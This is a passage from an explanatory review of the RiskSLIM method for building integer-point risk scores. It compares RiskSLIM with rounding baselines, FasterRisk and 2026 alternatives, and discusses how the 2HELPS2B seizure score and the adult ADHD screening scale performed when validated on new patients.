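RiskSLIM probably did better than the other methods because it chose better features, not because they rounded their coefficients. The four-feature regression kept its fractional coefficients and was free of most of the rules, but its AUC was only 0.742, lower than RiskSLIM's with whole numbers. The pooled methods chose from regressions with the same weakness, and only 12% of their candidates met all the rules.

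In the preprint, Ustun and Rudin also report a pooled version of rescaled rounding. It had a CAL of 12.2%, which polishing cut to 6.2%, and its AUC stayed below 0.74. Trying many regressions doesn't help much if converting each one distorts its probabilities.

The best pooled score also required the doctors to measure the frequency of one brain-wave pattern, which takes time. Its plot suggested that patients with a total of 3.5 might have more seizures than those with 4.0, and the doctors said such reversals would make them trust the predictions less. RiskSLIM's score gives 2 points each for two brain-wave findings and 1 point each for a third finding and a history of seizures. The observed risk rises steadily with the total.

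Keeping the table short lowered the AUC by about 0.04 compared with the regression with 29 features. The sign rules didn't contribute to this loss, because Ustun and Rudin got an AUC of 0.845 from 26 features with those rules alone. A fifth feature would have raised RiskSLIM's AUC to 0.816, but the doctors decided against it because the larger score included an item that could take longer to check.

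### How strong the baselines are

Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that their automatic baselines leave out human judgment and so may not match real practice. Experts often choose the features before anyone fits a regression, and they may pick a scaling factor by eye. These choices could make a score better or worse than the baselines.

The penalty on large coefficients puts rounded regression at a more specific disadvantage. The lasso usually needs a strong penalty to get from dozens of features down to five, and that penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features that remain. Plain rounding then turns many of them into zeros. The small regression that Ustun and Rudin print for the seizure data gives a history of seizures a coefficient of 0.03, while RiskSLIM gives it one point. A builder can avoid much of the shrinkage by using the lasso only to choose features and then fitting an ordinary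 regression to them. The benchmark doesn't include this two-step baseline.

The benchmark also selects regressions by AUC, which doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Selecting by CAL would be risky because a model that gives everyone the same score can still do well on it. Cross-validated logistic loss would have avoided both problems and been closer to what RiskSLIM optimizes.

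Other researchers have found that simple rounding can work well. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, studied select-regress-and-round, which picks a few features, fits a regression to them, and rescales and rounds the coefficients. In pretrial release decisions, the resulting rules did much better than judges and about as well as more complex models, called random forests, that used all the available features. The comparison with judges relies on estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The team found a similar pattern for simple rules in 22 other areas.

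These results are about ranking cases and making decisions, not about whether 30 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. They agree with the AUC figures in Ustun and Rudin's own benchmark, where rescaled rounding and unit weighting were often close to RiskSLIM. Someone who only needs to rank people and has few rules about what the table may contain may therefore gain little from exact optimization. The case for RiskSLIM is stronger if users will act on the probabilities or if the table has to satisfy many rules.

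## Clinical use and the methods that followed

The two best-known scores built with RiskSLIM, both from 2017, are 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients, and a six-question screen for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. Researchers have since tried both on new patients, which is a harder test than cross-validation.

### 2HELPS2B

Many seizures in very ill patients show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Recording someone for days is expensive, so hospitals want to know early who needs it. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built the 2HELPS2B risk score to help identify these patients, using the data from the four-input experiment described earlier. They started with 24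 candidate variables, allowed points from −10 to 10, compared models of different sizes, and chose one with six items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges (bursts of rhythmic activity lasting under 10 seconds) | 2 |
| Lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta activity, or bilateral independent periodic discharges (three kinds of repeating pattern) | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
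| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| "Plus" features (extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern) | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

In cross-validation, the score had a calibration error (CAL) of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.819. A rounded regression under the same limits ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its CAL was 8.9%. An unrounded regression with 21 variables had a CAL of 2.0% and an AUC of 0.837.

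Published descriptions of these data differ. Struck and colleagues say the recordings came from three institutions, while Ustun and Rudin say 41 hospitals. Both give a total of 5,427 recordings, but Struck and colleagues' counts for each score add up to 5,742, which also fits their seizure rate of 12.5%.

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) reported the first large test of the score on patients who had not been in the original study. They applied it unchanged to 2,111 patients at six centers.

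| Total score | Predicted risk | Observed in the original data | Observed in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% at 5, over 95% above that | 84% at 5, 92% at 6 | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, close to the original figure. The calibration error was 4.0%, which met the team's target of under 5%, although the 95% confidence interval ran up to 6.2%. (Their version squares the gaps before averaging them, so it gives large gaps more weight than the CAL used elsewhere here.)

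This is a good result because seizures were far more common among the new patients (22.3% compared with 12.5%), and a difference like that often makes a score's predicted risks inaccurate. Here the risk at each total barely changed, so the new group must have included more patients with high totals.

The score's clearest error is at a total of 2, where it predicts a 27% risk but 34% of patients in each dataset had seizures. RiskSLIM can't predict 34% because its fixed scale of risks jumps from 26.9% to 50.0%. A hospital could correct this without changing the points by printing the observed percentages under the table, as CHADS2's developers did.

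Struck and colleagues also calculated the score from only the first hour of EEG, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. The calibration error was 4.2%. Seizures followed in 3.1% of patients with a total of 0, 12.0% of those with a total of 1 and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. The team recommends stopping after the first hour for a total of 0, recording for 12 hours for a total of 1, and recording for at least 24 hours for anything higher. They estimate that this schedule would miss a later seizure in 3% to 4% of each group. They chose the times using the same patients, so the schedule still needs to be tested on other patients. The study includes only people whose doctors had ordered a long EEG and excludes those monitored after cardiac arrest.

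Two later studies give weaker support. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020) found that the score had an AUC of 0.81 in 1,528 patients, compared with 0.84 for a regression that could use 18 EEG findings and several clinical factors. But their patients came from the same research database as the original data, so the two groups may overlap.

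Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score on new patients at one hospital in Taiwan, using routine EEGs, which usually last 20 to 30 minutes. They excluded recordings that already showed a seizure, which left 644. No patient with a total of 0 had a seizure within 24 hours, compared with 12% of those with a total of 1 and all five of those with 4 or more. The AUC was 0.881. However, the hospital had no continuous EEG, so its doctors could have missed seizures without visible signs, and the true rate at a total of 0 may be higher.

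### The adult ADHD scale

People taking the ADHD scale report how often they have had each of six problems, choosing from five answers between "never" and "very often". Each answer adds a whole number of points that depends on the question, and a total of 14 or more is a positive screen. Users therefore mostly need a yes or no, so calibration matters less than for 2HELPS2B.

Ustun, Adler and colleagues developed the scale on 119 people from a household survey and 218 members of a managed care plan, then tested it on 300 others (*World Health Organization Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Self-Report*, 2017). The 300 were people seeking an evaluation at an ADHD clinic in New York and a comparison group from primary care, according to Healio's *Researchers develop updated adult ADHD screening scale* (2017).

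In *Evaluation of the German Version of the Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Ballmann, Kölle and colleagues (2022) tested the German translation on patients from 23 general practices and an ADHD clinic. They also reviewed studies of three other translations. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with ADHD who screen positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who screen negative.

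| People tested | New people? | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household and managed care samples | No | 14 | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| New York clinic sample | Yes | 14 | 91.9% | 74.0% |
| German practices and clinic | Yes | 14 | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Italian male adolescents | Yes | 14 | 75% | 65% |
| French-language sample | Yes | Chosen on this sample | 84.3% | 91.9% |
| Turkish outpatients | Yes | 10, calculated on this sample | 85.1% | 89.5% |

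The scale's specificity was 96% in the data used to build it but 74% in the New York sample. Part of that drop may be overfitting, but the New York test was also harder, because people who seek an ADHD evaluation but don't have it often have complaints similar to those of people who do. The French and Turkish studies tested the questions on new people, but their accuracy figures are probably too favorable because each study set its own cutoff. The Italian study used the original cutoff, but on people much younger than the scale is meant for.

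Ustun and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.94 for the first samples and 0.83 for the clinic. Each figure equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity, which is the AUC of a yes-or-no answer at a single cutoff. The AUC of the full point total would normally be higher.

A positive screen is much less likely to be correct where ADHD is rare. In the samples used to build the scale, weighted so that 8.2% of people had ADHD, 67.3% of those who screened positive had it. Ballmann and colleagues give a prevalence of about 3% for German adults. At that prevalence, and with the error rates in their sample, only about 1 in 10 people who screen positive would have ADHD. Specificity may be higher in the general population than in their sample, which would raise this share.

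The German study also compared the scale with its predecessor, which had lower sensitivity (87.6%) and higher specificity (85.1%). The comparison favors the older scale because the researchers used it in the diagnostic procedure that served as their standard.

### FasterRisk

*FasterRisk*, a 2022 method by Jiachang Liu, Cynthia Rudin and their colleagues, deals with two of RiskSLIM's weaknesses, its coarse scale and its long running times. It keeps the logistic loss, the limit on model size and the whole-number points, but adds a multiplier and replaces the exact search with three faster steps.

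1. **Find a good model with fractional coefficients.** The algorithm tries each feature on its own and keeps the ten best one-feature models. It then tries adding every other feature to each of the ten, keeps the ten best two-feature models, and continues up to the size limit. This is called a beam search. With 36 features and a limit of five, it makes about 1,400 trial additions, while there are 376,992 possible sets of five.
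2. **Collect near-equal models.** It takes the best model, swaps one feature for another and refits the coefficients. By default, it accepts a replacement if the loss rises by no more than 30%.
3. **Round each model under many multipliers.** It tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that brings the largest coefficient to 5. For each, it multiplies the coefficients and rounds them one at a time, choosing at every step the change that least raises an upper limit on the loss. It keeps the multiplier with the lowest loss.

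The first step limits the number of features directly instead of using a penalty, so it avoids the shrunken coefficients of the regressions in Ustun and Rudin's benchmark. The beam search can still miss the best set, because it relies on a good five-feature model containing a good four-feature model. Two features that are useful only together may never get through the early rounds.

The result is a collection of scores, so a doctor can pick one whose items are familiar or easy to measure. One score for the mammography data gives +4 for an irregular shape, +3 for age 60 or over, +2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a circumscribed margin.

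A total of 2 on this score means a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 3 means 57.6%. One point adds about 0.31 to the log-odds, compared with 1 for a RiskSLIM point, because the multiplier is about 3.3. Between 26.9% and 73.1%, a RiskSLIM score with yes-or-no items can only predict 50.0%, while this one can predict 28.6%, 35.2%, 42.4%, 50.0%, 57.6%, 64.8% and 71.4%. For a woman under 60 with an irregular shape and none of the other listed features, RiskSLIM's mammography score gives a risk of 73.1% and this one gives 64.8%.

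On the finer scale, five points multiply the odds by only about 4.6, compared with 148 in RiskSLIM. A large multiplier therefore suits outcomes with several moderate predictors better than those with a single overwhelming predictor. The mushroom data have such a predictor, and the algorithm can choose a multiplier close to 1 for them.

### Why FasterRisk can beat a certified optimum

Liu and colleagues compared FasterRisk with RiskSLIM on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and a 15-minute limit for RiskSLIM. FasterRisk had the higher AUC on both the training and test data, with the largest leads on COMPAS, a rearrest dataset, and FICO, a credit dataset. RiskSLIM often reached the time limit.

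| Dataset | Largest model size at which RiskSLIM finished |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer (mammo) | All sizes tested |
| Poisonous mushroom | 7 |
| Income over $50,000 (adult) | 4 |
| Client opens a bank account (bank) | 3 |
| COMPAS | 2 |
| FICO | 1 |

Ustun and Rudin found similar limits in their experiments, where the solver certified only the breast cancer and mushroom scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the early failures on COMPAS and FICO to the large number of highly correlated features. When they gave RiskSLIM an hour to run, FasterRisk still performed much better.

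RiskSLIM proves a table optimal only among tables with a multiplier of 1. FasterRisk also considers other multipliers, so it can find a table with a lower loss than RiskSLIM's proven optimum. Where RiskSLIM timed out, it had not proved any table optimal.

Liu and colleagues attribute FasterRisk's lead to the multiplier. RiskSLIM finished its search on the breast cancer data, so an incomplete search can't explain the lead there. On the other datasets RiskSLIM was stopped early, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stopping it from that of the multiplier's finer scale.

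Unlike RiskSLIM, FasterRisk does not prove that its scores are optimal. The FasterRisk paper proves a limit on how much rounding can raise the loss above that of the fractional model, but this limit applies only to the last step, and nothing guarantees that the beam search found the best features. If a FasterRisk score performs badly, the builder can't rule out a better table of the same size.

In principle, a builder could get both a finer scale and a certificate by entering each "yes" in RiskSLIM's data as 1/3 instead of 1, so that each point adds 1/3 to the log-odds. The certificate would apply only to that multiplier, and the search might take longer because a finer scale allows more tables with almost the same loss.

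### New objectives in 2026

Some newer methods optimize a different objective. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) starts from RiskSLIM's formulation but replaces the logistic loss with buffered AUC, a measure of ranking. The AUC itself is hard to optimize because it jumps whenever two cases swap places in the ranking. Buffered AUC never exceeds the AUC and is easier to optimize.

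For each pair of one positive and one negative case, the method computes

penalty = max(0, negative case's total − positive case's total + 1)

The penalty is 0 if the positive case scores at least one point higher than the negative case, 1 if they tie, and larger if the positive case scores lower. The method minimizes the average penalty plus a small term that grows with the size of the points. In the earlier example, the ill patients have totals of 2 and 0 and the healthy ones have 1 and −1, so three pairs have no penalty and one has a penalty of 2. The average penalty is 0.5, so the buffered AUC is 0.5, while the ordinary AUC is 0.75.

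Shiina and colleagues limit the number of questions instead of the number of features. Four age bands then count as one question, which is closer to the work a nurse has to do. Their scores often had a better AUC than those from penalized and stepwise regression, and took at most a few minutes to compute. They didn't compare their method with RiskSLIM, so their results don't show whether changing the objective improves on it.

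The new objective also has no intercept and doesn't reward accurate probabilities, so a user who wants percentages has to fit the conversion from scores afterwards. It needs a variable for every pair of cases, which means about 230,000 variables for the mammography data and about 194 million for the income data. RiskSLIM's cuts avoid this growth because computing each one takes a single pass through the cases.

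Another 2026 approach uses net benefit as the objective. Net benefit measures how useful a score is for a decision at a chosen risk cutoff:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × cutoff / (1 − cutoff)) / number of cases

If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 10%, one needless treatment cancels a ninth of the benefit of treating a patient who needs it. Weighing errors by a single cutoff in this way suits a score with one agreed use. A hospital that uses different cutoffs for different treatments has more reason to want calibrated risks across the whole range, which RiskSLIM aims to provide.

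AgentScore, also from 2026, uses language models to write the items of a checklist. Its comparison limited RiskSLIM to points of −1, 0 and 1. This limit makes the comparison fair for checklists, but a poor test of RiskSLIM as people normally use it. Under it, 2HELPS2B could not give two points for brief rhythmic discharges, and the RiskSLIM mammography score could not subtract two for a circumscribed margin.

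### Choosing between the tools

The strongest reason to use RiskSLIM is that it can enforce hard rules about the table. FasterRisk lets the builder limit the number of features and set a separate range of points for each one, which is enough to fix an item's sign. But it can't enforce rules that link items, such as allowing only one of two related measurements. The builder can search its collection for a table that complies, but there may be none. In the four-input seizure experiment, most of the pooled candidates broke at least one rule.

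RiskSLIM is also the better choice for someone who needs to prove that no small table can do better on the training data, for example to persuade a hospital to accept a longer one. The proof requires the solver to finish, which the evidence above suggests is realistic for a few dozen features and up to about four items, or for data with a few very strong predictors. With many correlated features, the solver may run for an hour without producing a proof, and FasterRisk is more practical.

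The choice of method may depend first on access to software. The risk-slim package needs CPLEX, which a company may have to pay for, while FasterRisk needs no commercial solver and its code is public. R users can try the riskscores package, which keeps the model small and the points whole numbers during fitting instead of rounding at the end.

A builder can run RiskSLIM and FasterRisk with the same size limit and compare their cross-validated loss. If RiskSLIM has certified its score but FasterRisk's loss is much lower, the coarse scale is probably the cause, and a multiplier is worth using. If the losses are close, the builder can keep the certified table.
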